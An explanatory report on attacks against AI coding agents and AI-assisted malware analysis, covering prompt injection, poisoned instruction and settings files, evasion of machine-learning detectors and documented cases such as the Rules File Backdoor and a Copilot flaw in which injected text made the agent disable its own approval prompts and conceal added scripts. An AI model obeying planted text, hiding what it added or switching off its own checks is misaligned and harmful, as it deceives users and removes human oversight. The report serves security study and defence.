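# Attacks on AI systems through their configuration and through text written for the model

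## Agents, their configuration and what evading a defence means

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to read files, run commands or call online services while carrying out a task. Much of what steers an agent is ordinary written language, and much of it is in files that people other than the agent's user can change. Attackers plant or alter such files. They also put sentences addressed to language models inside malicious programs. Security teams now use these models to examine suspicious files, and the attackers hope the model will stop, refuse or report the program as clean. Both practices exploit the fact that language models receive their instructions and the material they are working on as a single run of text.

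### The path of one request

The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agents, most of them built for programming, and found that the smallest harness has about 100 lines while OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million. Harnesses differ much less in their central loop than in their size. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenClaw: the harness builds the context, calls the model, acts on its output, collects the result, checks that the text still fits in the context window, and starts again.

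*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces what happens when a developer asks Codex for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model receives this request at the end of a longer text, called the context. The context starts with a system message from OpenAI's server, followed by descriptions of the available tools, general instructions for the model, a note on which folders and network connections its commands may use, whatever the harness has gathered from instruction files, and the name of the current folder. Items in the context carry role labels (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of authority).

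The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file itself. To use a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and its arguments. In Bolin's example, it requests a shell command that displays the README.

The harness can intervene at this point. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code checks each request against its deny rules, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. By default, a command that only displays a file runs immediately, while an edit or most other shell commands bring up an approval prompt for a person to confirm the action.

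Once the command has run, the harness appends its output to the context and sends the longer sequence back to the model. The README is now in the same sequence as the developer's request, so whoever wrote the README has written part of the model's input. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one request, until the model produces a message for the developer instead of another tool call. If the context grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version.

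Agent products differ greatly in how they restrict the actions a model proposes. Codex, in the version that Barbaste and colleagues examined, combines written rules, a second language model that reviews actions in need of approval, and isolation by the operating system. OpenCode by default allows almost anything inside the project folder, and Pi runs its built-in tools without asking for approval. Users can also loosen the restrictions in stricter products. Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly every approval prompt, and Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated machines.

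### Settings files and instruction files

An agent's configuration is everything in storage that shapes how it behaves, and consists of settings and instructions. A settings file holds entries that the harness reads and enforces, such as permissions, connected tools and server addresses. An instruction file holds ordinary language for the model to follow, and the best-known filenames are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Instructions also include skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for a kind of task.

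A team that wants to stop its agent from publishing code can add a rule to a settings file that denies the publishing command. The harness will then refuse that command whatever the model produces. The team can instead write "never push directly to main" in an instruction file, and the model will probably comply. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says there is "no guarantee of strict compliance" with such files. The model may follow a file less closely if it is longer than about 200 lines, and if two rules conflict it may follow either one. Planted instructions are not certain to work either, so researchers measure their attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model followed them.

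An instruction file also cannot widen the agent's permissions, only change what the model attempts within them. This limit gives less protection than it seems to, because a working developer has usually approved many commands already.

Settings files are the more direct target. In Claude Code they can contain hooks, which are shell commands that the harness runs automatically at fixed points, such as before each tool call. In Codex, as Bolin notes, the address of the server that runs the model is a setting. An attacker who changes these settings does not need to persuade the model. Enforcement by software also has gaps. Anthropic warns that rules which try to restrict a command's arguments are fragile, and that a ban on reading a file does not stop a separate script from opening it.

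Who normally writes each piece, and when it takes effect, is easiest to see in one product. Anthropic's settings documentation and its guide to instruction files give this picture for Claude Code:

| Configuration | Who normally writes it | When the harness loads it | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed settings | The organisation's administrators | At the start; most changes apply at once | The harness; no other setting overrides them |
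| Personal settings | The developer | At the start; most changes apply at once | The harness |
| Project settings | Anyone who can commit to the shared repository | As above, but rules that allow actions wait until the developer trusts the folder | The harness |
| Personal instruction file | The developer | At the start of each session | The model's compliance |
| Project instruction file | Anyone who can commit to the shared repository | At the start; files in subfolders when the model reads something there | The model's compliance |
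| Skill | The developer, the team or an outside publisher | When a person invokes it or the model judges it relevant | The model's compliance |
| Memory notes | The model | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index at the start of each session | The model's compliance |

The project rows deserve the most attention because project files travel with the code. A developer who downloads a stranger's repository and starts an agent in it also loads the stranger's configuration. In Claude Code, a project setting overrides the developer's own general preference, although permission rules merge and a denial from any source takes precedence. The request to trust the folder exists for this situation. Products differ in what they load before the user grants that trust. Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi loads a repository's extensions and skills only after the user grants trust, but loads its instruction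 files regardless.

Edits to different configuration files also take effect at different times. Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits to the running session. It does not reread the main instruction file at every step, so according to Anthropic's *Give Claude context* (2026), an edit made mid-session usually takes effect only when the harness next condenses the conversation or when the next session starts. An attacker's change may therefore do nothing until a later session, when the developer is working on something else.

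Besides the people in the table's second column, the agent and any program that runs with the developer's rights can usually write to these files. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack through a dependency, a third-party package that a project relies on. When the package runs during a build, it can overwrite AGENTS.md, which the agent treats as trusted context. The attacker can already run code on the machine, but overwriting the file also lets them influence what the agent writes next.

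### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions in material it was only meant to process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in their CV asking the model to approve it for interview. The injection succeeds if the model follows that line as an instruction instead of treating it as part of the CV.

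A planted instruction file is a borderline case under this definition, because the model is supposed to follow instruction files. Both Codex and Claude Code deliver these files under the "user" label, the same label as the developer's own requests. Even a model that perfectly distinguished web pages from user messages would therefore follow a forged AGENTS.md. Rejecting it would require information about who wrote the file, which the context does not reliably contain.

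Older software faced a similar confusion and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that language models have nothing comparable, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

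Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) express the argument mathematically in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model first converts each token, a word or a fragment of one, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The same token gets the same numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate for telling them apart from the embeddings alone is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 when their distributions do not overlap. Trusted and untrusted text share words like "write" and "answer", so TV is below 1 and the error rate is above zero.

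That proof covers the raw embeddings. For deeper layers, where each token's numbers also reflect the text around it, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than prove it. The theorem also does not quantify the error. It rules out a guarantee of perfect prevention inside the model, but attacks could still succeed only rarely.

Models do register role labels, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that wording outweighed them. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activity, to recognise which label a passage carried. Then they relabelled real user messages as tool output. Across four models, the probe still classed the text as the user's with a probability of 76 to 88 per cent, and never gave "tool" more than 20 per cent. The probe's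 measure also predicted whether attacks would work. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, success rose from 2 per cent where the planted command registered least as user text to 70 per cent where it registered most. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far this holds for the largest commercial systems.

Researchers have tried to build a stronger mark into the model to distinguish instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data, so that a word is represented by different numbers in a document than in an instruction. Standard models don't do this. Pant and colleagues also exempt systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool may run, as a harness with fixed permission rules does. Such rules can block forbidden actions but can't detect whether the developer wanted a permitted one.

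### Defence evasion and AI-assisted analysis

Defence evasion, a term used in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, is anything an attacker does to avoid being detected or blocked. The practice is far older than language models. Packing compresses or encrypts a program's real code and unpacks it in memory only when the program runs, so a scan of the file on disk finds little to match. Obfuscation makes code hard to follow without changing what it does. The Windows program described in Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) used encrypted text and dummy tests that obscured the order of execution. Sandbox detection checks whether a program is running on an isolated machine like those analysts use. The same Windows program looked for the names of virtual-machine makers in the hardware details and quit if it found them.

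These methods hide the malicious code or keep it from running under observation. With model-facing text, which is placed where a model will read it and is meant to change what the model does, an attacker can leave the code in plain view and try to influence the model reading it. This became useful to attackers once analysts began using language models to read code.

AI-assisted analysis starts by extracting text from the file. A script is already text, but most programs consist of machine code, so ordinary software pulls out any readable strings and runs a decompiler, which reconstructs an approximation of the source code. A harness then places this material in the model's context with an instruction to describe the file and judge whether it is malicious. The model writes an explanation and a verdict, and other software or a human analyst acts on the verdict by blocking the file, raising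 an alert or letting it pass.

Check Point Research describes more elaborate set-ups in which the model works inside an analyst's decompiler, fetches one function after another and sometimes has permission to run shell commands. In every set-up, the attacker wrote the file, and any sentence in it that survives extraction enters the same context as the analyst's instruction.

Final review by a person is a weaker safeguard than one might hope. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* cites a study in which security professionals with generative AI did no better than beginners without it, and had trouble catching the tool's mistakes. Checking a verdict properly can take a trained analyst hours to weeks.

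Some programs are too large for a model to read in full. A single program can exceed 40 GB, and malware authors pad their files to slow inspection. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. A window of one million tokens holds a few megabytes of text, so a 40 GB file is roughly ten thousand times too big. The harness has to select, cut or summarise, and the model never examines what the harness leaves out. Splitting the file into pieces helps only partly, because two steps that run one after the other may be far apart in the file. Analysis can be slow even for easy files. Help Net Security reports a demonstration in which a group of agents needed 46 minutes to analyse a modest sample with no serious defences.

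Sometimes the analysis produces no verdict because the model reaches a time or token limit or declines to answer. The surrounding software fails open if it then lets the file through, and fails closed if it blocks the file. The second model that reviews actions in Codex, for example, fails closed: it blocks the action if the review times out or returns a garbled answer. If a malware scanner fails open, an attacker can get a file through by preventing a verdict, without convincing the model that the file is harmless.

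The attacks therefore have two targets, the agent that does the work and the model that inspects the attacker's file. An attacker reaches the agent through its configuration or the material it handles.

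## Before 2025: from deceiving classifiers to instructing language models

Malware detectors based on machine learning were on sale years before language models could read code. Such a detector is a classifier that reduces a file to a list of measurements called features, such as the system functions the file imports and the readable strings it contains, and computes a score from them. Training on large collections of harmless and malicious files determines how much each feature affects the score. An attacker who learns which features make a file score as harmless can add them to malware.

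### Evading a classifier

A classifier gives each file x a score f(x), where a higher score means more suspicious, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold θ. The attacker has a malicious file with f(x) > θ and wants a changed file x′ that does the same thing when it runs but has f(x′) < θ. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) treats this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the lowest score within a fixed distance of the original file. The attacker wants the lowest score, not just one below θ, because the defender can catch a file that barely passes by lowering the threshold slightly.

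The attacker does not need a copy of the detector. Biggio and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the features and the type of classifier but not its learned weights. This attacker collects similar files, trains a substitute classifier on them and designs the attack against the substitute. The substitute is more accurate if the attacker can send the files to the real detector and train on its outputs.

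Programs are harder to alter than photographs because a careless change to a program's bytes usually breaks the program, whereas any change to a photograph's pixels still gives a photograph. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) therefore set conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must have the means to make the change, the program must behave as before, the result must look plausible, and the change must survive any processing the defender does before the analysis. The easiest way to meet these conditions is to add material and leave the original code unchanged.

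A small example shows why adding material can be enough. Suppose a detector gives a program 4 points if it can write into other programs' memory, 3 if part of it is encrypted, and 2 if it contacts a server by IP address instead of by name. The detector subtracts half a point for every string that also occurs in well-known legitimate software, and it raises an alarm if the score exceeds 5. The weights are w = (4, 3, 2, −0.5). Malware with all three suspicious features and none of those strings is x = (1, 1, 1, 0), and its score is w·x = 4 + 3 + 2 = 9.

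Removing the encryption would expose the code and lower the score only to 6, so the detector would still flag the file. Appending nine familiar strings gives x′ = (1, 1, 1, 9) and a score of 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, so the file passes. The program never uses the strings, so it runs as before. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) describes evading a linear Android malware detector in the same form, as a search for the permitted change that minimizes w·x′.

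If the defender capped the deduction for familiar strings at 2 points, this malware would never score below 7. But a legitimate game whose anti-cheating software has all three suspicious features would also score 7, and the detector would block it.

Similar additions also work against the more complicated detectors in real use. In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) inserted sections from harmless programs where the malware would never execute them. Their method minimises f(x ⊕ s) + λ·C(s), where s lists how much of each harmless section to insert, x ⊕ s is the resulting file, f is the detector's score for that file, C(s) is the number of bytes inserted, and λ sets how heavily size counts against evasion. The attacker only needs to submit files and read the detector's output.

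One target, a detector built from decision trees, normally caught 95 per cent of malware. An attack that used up to about 500 queries per file and added about 1.2 MB of material cut this to 14 per cent. When a size penalty held the additions to about 356 KB, the detector still caught 57 per cent. An attacker who saw only the detector's verdict, not its score, could reduce detection to 21 per cent.

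Demetrio and colleagues then submitted 200 of the altered files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus programs. On average, 47 of the programs detected each original file and 35 detected each altered one, although the attack had never been tuned against those programs. Random bytes accounted for nearly half of that drop. Packing did not help against the study's two detectors. A common packer barely changed the scores of malicious programs and raised those of harmless ones, probably because the training data contained many packed malicious files and few packed harmless ones.

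### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber showed that a commercial product had the same weakness as the toy detector. *Cylance, I Kill You!* describes how the firm's researchers reverse-engineered the antivirus engine of Cylance, a company that heavily promoted its use of machine learning. The engine converted each Windows program into about 7,000 features, which a neural network turned into 256 values, then another 256, and finally one score. Scores ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless, so an attacker had to raise a malicious file's score.

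A separate mechanism could override the network for programs that closely resembled a few dozen known families. Imitating one of those families would have meant changing thousands of features. But one of them was an online game, and Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had also trained the main network to favour it. Many of the features depended on which strings a file contained, so the researchers extracted the game's strings and appended them to a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords. Its score rose from −852 to 999.

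They then added the same strings to 384 malicious files. SecurityWeek reported that over 83 per cent went undetected. Adding the strings several times raised the share to 88.54 per cent, which fits a model that counts each repetition as further evidence that a file is safe.

BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, countered that the technique bypassed only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. However, Skylight Cyber had run altered files on machines protected by Cylance, and no other component had stopped them. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (CERT Coordination Center, 2019) reports that the technique succeeded 50 per cent of the time in Cylance's internal tests. Even at that rate, an attacker with several pieces of malware would soon find one that passed, without rewriting any code.

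BlackBerry's fix had three parts: tampering checks in the software that reads the file, a model that detects when a few features carry too much weight, and removal of the features easiest to manipulate. Cylance began deploying it on 21 July, three days after the disclosure. Based on experience with image recognition, the CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still succeed by manipulating the remaining features. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

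Research since then supports that expectation, with one qualification. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking program on a substitute detector. At each step, the program either inserted another fragment of harmless code into a malicious Android app or submitted the app to the real target, which returned only a verdict. The attack succeeded in 78.8 per cent of cases on average across seven detectors. The researchers then retrained detectors on malware altered in this way (adversarial training), which cut the success rate below 17 per cent, even for an attacker with full access to the detector. The protection weakened once attackers had modifications that were not used in the training.

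### Text that works through its meaning

When an analyst uses a language model, the analyst's instruction q and the text extracted from the file x form one sequence. The model produces a report y with probability P(y | q, x), which depends on the whole sequence. An attacker can add text t to the file to make the model more likely to call the file harmless or give no verdict. Unlike the strings in the toy detector, which have fixed weights, t has an effect that depends on its meaning in the context of the rest of the sequence.

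The notes "this program deletes the backups and keeps the logs" and "this program deletes the logs and keeps the backups" contain the same words, so a detector that only counts words gets identical features from both. A language model can tell them apart, which makes it useful for analysis but also means that it can understand a request. The toy detector would react to a request only if the request happened to contain words on the list of familiar strings.

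| | Malware classifier | Language model reading a file |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker exploits | The weights that training gave to particular features | The model's readiness to follow instructions anywhere in its context |
| Effect on the running program | None, if the added bytes are never used | None, if the text is in a comment or an unused string |
| Repeatability | An unchanged detector gives the same file the same score | The answer can vary between runs, and with the analyst's wording |
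| What the attacker must know | The features and weights, or enough to train a substitute or test many variants | Often only that a model will read the file |

The most important difference in practice is how much the attacker needs to know. Skylight Cyber had to reverse-engineer a commercial product before it could choose its strings, whereas someone writing for a language model can start with an ordinary sentence. But a malware developer with a copy of a fixed classifier can check that a file passes before releasing it, while text that works on a language model one day may not work the next. A request to a model can also expose the file to anyone who searches for such requests. The first known malware containing this kind of text appeared in 2025.

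Language models can also fail in ways closer to the older attacks on classifiers. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) placed small but important bugs inside familiar-looking code. Models tended to recognise the pattern and overlook the bug, even after an explicit warning, and the same examples worked across models and programming languages. Because the code contained no instructions, removing every sentence addressed to a model would not stop this attack.

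### Instructions from a third party

In 2022 most discussion of prompt injection concerned users who typed their own attacks into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who never talks to the model, but puts instructions in a web page, email or code package and waits for someone else's model to retrieve it. They named this indirect prompt injection. The victim may be a user who made an ordinary request, such as asking for tomorrow's weather.

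The researchers tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser. They hid text in web pages on their own machines. In one session, the chatbot asked friendly questions until the user gave their name, then offered a link containing it. The hidden text specified only the goal, and the model came up with the conversation itself. Bing Chat normally ended a session if a user typed known prompts for bypassing its rules, but it followed the same kind of prompt when the prompt came from a page, apparently because the filter did not check text from web pages.

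Other tests used applications the researchers had built on GPT-4, with simulated search, email and memory. In the email test, a message caused the model to forward the malicious text it contained to people in the address book, so the text could spread like a computer worm. In the memory test, the model saved part of the injected text as a note. After the researchers reset the application, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation. It then read the note and came under the attacker's influence again, talking like a pirate. This is an early version of an attack through stored configuration, since the planted text outlasted its original session.

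Attacks on AI-assisted analysis also have forerunners here. Hidden text made Bing Chat give false summaries of search results. In another test, the text contained instructions to complete a long task before answering, and the model often timed out without producing anything. Greshake and colleagues named automated defences such as spam filters among the possible targets.

They showed that these attacks were possible but reported no success rates, because a conversation can develop in too many ways to score easily, and Bing Chat was a closed product that Microsoft could change at any time. They said that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attacks needed. Their weakest result was on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. An instruction in a package's comments could affect its suggestions, but much less so in larger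 programs, where Copilot selected its context from many files. In 2023 Copilot suggested code for a person to accept. Coding agents now open files and run commands themselves, so an instruction in a package can have consequences before anyone reads the result.

### How an instruction becomes an action

Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. The comparison is inexact, because a processor carries out a machine instruction exactly as written, while a language model interprets a sentence together with the rest of its context and may or may not comply with it. If the model's output is only text, as with the pirate accent, nothing else happens. If the output is a tool call, the harness performs the action with the permissions the user has given the agent.

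The attack can therefore fail if the model doesn't follow the planted text or if the harness refuses the action. Whether the harness refuses depends on the product and how its owner has set it up. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the same skill file runs in an isolated environment through Anthropic's API but can run with the user's full local permissions in Claude Code. Claude Code has since added optional isolation.

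Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, examined what applications do with a model's output. RCE, or remote code execution, means running code of one's choice on someone else's machine. They studied frameworks such as LangChain, which developers use to build applications around a model. In a typical application, a visitor to a website asks a question about some data. The framework inserts the question into a prompt, and the model writes a short program to find the answer. The framework runs the program on the company's server and returns the result. A visitor who can steer what the model writes can therefore choose what code the server runs.

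Liu and colleagues built a tool that starts from the functions that execute code and traces backwards to the functions that application developers call. It found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read or write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. These figures come from the final version of the paper, published in 2024. The first version reported 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023).

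The researchers also tested 51 applications and successfully attacked 17 of them, 16 through code execution and one through database injection. They chose applications that seemed likely to use vulnerable frameworks, so the one-in-three success rate can't be generalized to all applications.

Unlike ordinary software, a model asked for the result of a program may produce a plausible answer without running the program. The researchers therefore first gave each application three tasks that a model could hardly solve by guessing, such as computing the hash of a random string. A hash is a long number that changes completely if one character of the string changes. An application had to get at least two tasks right before the researchers accepted that it was running code. Of the 11 frameworks, only Auto-GPT, an early agent, had no vulnerability that the researchers counted. It ran the model's code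 in a container, separate from the host machine's files and permissions, so the code could do little damage.

The attacker in this study was a visitor to the application who typed the malicious request directly, whereas in the work of Greshake and colleagues it was a stranger whose text the model retrieved. An agent that reads strangers' files and also runs commands combines these situations, because a stranger's text can cause code to run on the user's machine.

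Later products still have a path from model output to execution. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined security advisories on GitHub and classed 20 of them as cases where a system gave a model too much power to act, and 18 as prompt injection. In one, attacker-controlled text influenced the arguments of a tool call, and the software passed them to an interface that executed them without adequate checks. This is essentially the flaw that Liu and colleagues described in 2023.

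### How far the comparison with databases holds

Programmers recognised the similarity to SQL injection as soon as they began building on GPT-3. A vulnerable website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, for example between two quotation marks where a username belongs. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the username early and can then add another command.

In September 2022, the programmer Simon Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection. He hoped that model providers would offer something like a parameterised query, with the instruction in one field and the untrusted text in another. Later that month, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he did not know how to prevent the attack reliably, although SQL injection had a known solution.

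The comparison describes both the cause and the damage well. In each case, a program joins trusted and untrusted text, and whatever interprets the result may act on all of it. An injected database command can do only what the website's account may do, and an injected sentence can use only the tools and permissions that the agent has. David C's post for the NCSC advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to those tools, and to limit the tools with fixed rules outside the model. Restricting a database account is a familiar precaution of the same kind.

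As David C argued, the comparison does not extend to the fix. Parameterised queries work because the database fixes the structure of the command before it receives the visitor's text, and a model has no such stage. Model providers later introduced role labels, which resemble the two fields Willison had wanted, but Ye and colleagues found that the wording of a text could influence a model more than its label. Researchers have since tried to build firmer boundaries into and around models.

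Planted instructions are also harder to filter out than database attacks. An attack on a database needs particular symbols in particular places, and software can neutralise them. In ordinary language, the same request can be worded in many ways, and Liu and colleagues point out that very different prompts can lead a model to write identical code. Planted instructions are also less reliable, because a model may ignore them, whereas a database executes a valid injected command every time.

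Parameterised queries, the database's own protection, can stop working when a model writes the commands. They protect a command whose structure a programmer has fixed in advance. If an application lets the model compose the whole command from a visitor's question, the structure depends on the visitor's words. The remaining protections are checking or rewriting the finished query and restricting what the database account may do.

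People also want different things from the two systems. No customer's name ever needs to work as a database command, so a database can keep data and commands completely separate without losing any useful function. But people do want agents to follow some of the instructions they find, such as the steps for building a project in its README. A boundary that stopped the model from acting on any text in a file would also prevent much of the work people want it to do.

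Product design has moved further from the database model since 2023. Li and colleagues compare three ways of extending what a model can do. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in 2023 and shut them down in April 2024. Plugins offered a fixed list of operations with defined input types, and ran on the provider's servers after a mandatory review. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, followed in November 2024. It kept the defined inputs but let tools run on the user's machine and required no review. Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, replaced the defined inputs with instructions in ordinary language, often with scripts.

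Li and colleagues rate the boundary between instructions and data as sound in plugins, partial in the Model Context Protocol and absent in skills. The rating for plugins is generous, because it concerns how the model calls a tool and not what the tool returns. Greshake and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that a plugin could retrieve a document containing instructions. An attacker who writes a skill does not need to hide instructions in a retrieved document, because the model is meant to follow the whole skill file.

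## 2025 to spring 2026: researchers show that an agent's configuration can be rewritten

A malicious skill affects only the people who install it. But between March 2025 and April 2026, security researchers published five demonstrations of attacks through the configuration of agents that developers were already using. In some cases, a person or a program put the harmful file in place. In others, the attacker only had to put text where the agent would read it, and the agent then rewrote its own files.

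### From a single injection to a lasting change

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that a stranger has reported on a public issue tracker. The harness fetches the report and adds it to the context. The report also contains a request to change one of the agent's configuration files. If the model complies, it produces a tool call that edits the file. Coding agents routinely edit files, so the harness may save the change without asking anyone.

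When the session ends, the harness discards the context, including the stranger's report, but the edited file remains. The harness loads that file with the rest of the configuration at the start of the next session, which gives the stranger's lines the same standing as the developer's. A filter that checks incoming issues and web pages would miss these lines, because the second session need not read any issues or pages to load them.

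An unreliable attack is much more useful if its effect persists. Suppose an agent reads the planted text in each of 20 sessions and has an independent 5 per cent chance of following it each time. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the effect ends with the session, the attacker controls one session on average. If the first success permanently changes a settings file, the attacker also benefits from every later session, and the average rises to about eight. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to respond similarly to the same text, but one success is still enough to change the file. Rates in tests can also be far higher than 5 per cent; Vaughan (2026) reports 84.7 per cent for requests to weaken an agent's configuration in a July 2026 benchmark.

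A changed settings file takes effect whether or not the model complies, and it can also turn off approval prompts. Normally, a harmful command runs only if the model requests it and a person approves it. Once the prompts are off, no later command needs a person's approval. If the agent can edit project files without approval, and one of those files controls the prompts, an attacker can turn the prompts off without triggering one.

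### Instructions that reviewers cannot see

In the earliest of the five demonstrations, a developer installs the malicious file believing it is harmless. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reads instructions on a team's coding conventions from rules files, and GitHub Copilot accepts similar files. Developers copy these files from public collections and from each other's projects. In March 2025 the firm Pillar Security showed that such a file could contain instructions invisible to human readers. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) calls this attack the Rules File Backdoor.

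The attack relies on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in digital text. Some characters are invisible and tell software, for example, to join neighbouring letters or to switch between left-to-right and right-to-left text. An attacker can encode a whole message in invisible characters. The developer's editor doesn't display them, but the model receives them with the rest of the file and can decode the message.

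Pillar's test file looked like a short guide to writing good web pages, but it contained hidden instructions to add an extra script and not mention it. The instructions presented the script as a security requirement to make a refusal less likely. When the researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, it produced one that loaded a script from an attacker-controlled site, and it did not mention the script in its reply. Pillar recorded the same attack on Copilot. Pillar gave no success rates, so the test showed that the attack could work but not how often.

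Once a team adds the file to a project, it affects every later session for everyone working on the project, and people who copy the project usually copy the file too. Pillar found that the hidden characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers approve contributions, so ordinary review was little help.

Pillar told Cursor about the attack on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to this position after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub received the report on 12 March and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing the suggestions they accept.

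GitHub had a point, since anyone who read the generated page could have seen the extra script. But a developer who asks for a routine page may not read every line of it, and a person checking the rules file could not see the malicious instructions. On 1 May GitHub began to show a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text, which helps reviewers catch a malicious file before it affects any code.

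### An agent that could turn off its own approval prompts

Copilot's approval prompts gave users another chance to stop an attack, but researchers found that the agent could disable them. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, explains how this worked in Microsoft's code editor VS Code. Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without approval, and it saved its changes immediately instead of first showing them to the developer. VS Code also had an experimental setting, available in its standard version, that turned off all of Copilot's confirmations. The editor read this setting from a file in the project folder, so Copilot could turn it on without approval.

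The researcher placed instructions in a source code file and then used Copilot's chat with that file. The model followed the instructions and added the setting. The confirmations stopped at once, without a new session. The model then ran a command that opened the computer's calculator, which security researchers often use as harmless proof that an attacker could have started any program. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux, and the planted text could specify a different command for each. In another demonstration, the hijacked agent downloaded malware that put the machine under the control of a remote server.

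The researcher also tried the attack with invisible instructions, as Pillar had done. It worked several times but was much less reliable. Models often refused, and VS Code usually flagged the unusual characters. Invisible text may therefore hide an attack from human reviewers but make it fail more often.

Microsoft received the report on 29 June 2025, reproduced the attack, and later said it had already been tracking the problem. It released a fix in August. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the CVE register, a public list of known software flaws. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) gives its severity as 7.8 out of 10 and notes that Microsoft considered exploitation less likely. In the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation as of 13 August, but rated the possible technical impact as total.

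Losing the prompts mattered because the models could not reliably resist planted text without them. The Stack reports that when Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, tested Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best, but he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that people needed to keep monitoring the model's actions.

Copilot could make other dangerous changes besides disabling confirmations. Embrace The Red pointed out that the agent could write to a file listing tasks for VS Code to run, or add a malicious tool server. Developers often use several agents on one project, so an attacker could make one agent loosen the restrictions on another. The post recommended that a person approve each file change before the agent makes it.

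Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also found the Copilot flaw independently, as had Ari Marzouk, whom ReversingLabs identifies as a senior security researcher at Microsoft. In November 2025 Marzouk announced that he had bypassed the August fix and that Microsoft had recently released another fix, for a flaw numbered CVE-2025-64660. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces his post.

The following month Marzouk disclosed more than 30 flaws in AI coding products under the name IDEsaster. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a program such as VS Code in which developers write and test code. According to The Hacker News (2025), he had found the flaws over six months, 24 of them had CVE numbers, and the affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code and Cline.

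Marzouk's attacks used the editor the agent runs in. Editors had long read settings from a project folder and acted on them, for instance by starting a helper program from a location given in the settings. This was fairly safe as long as a person made the edits. But an agent that follows planted text can change the same settings, and the editor will still act on them. Protecting the agent's own permission settings does not prevent these attacks.

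Marzouk told The Hacker News that the makers of these products "effectively ignore the base software" when they consider possible attacks, and treat its features as safe because they are old. He was most surprised that several attack chains worked on every AI-based editor he tested. Since many products share the same underlying editor, he estimated that the problem affected millions of users. The estimate covers everyone who had the vulnerable software, far more people than anyone would have attacked.

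### Project files that start programs

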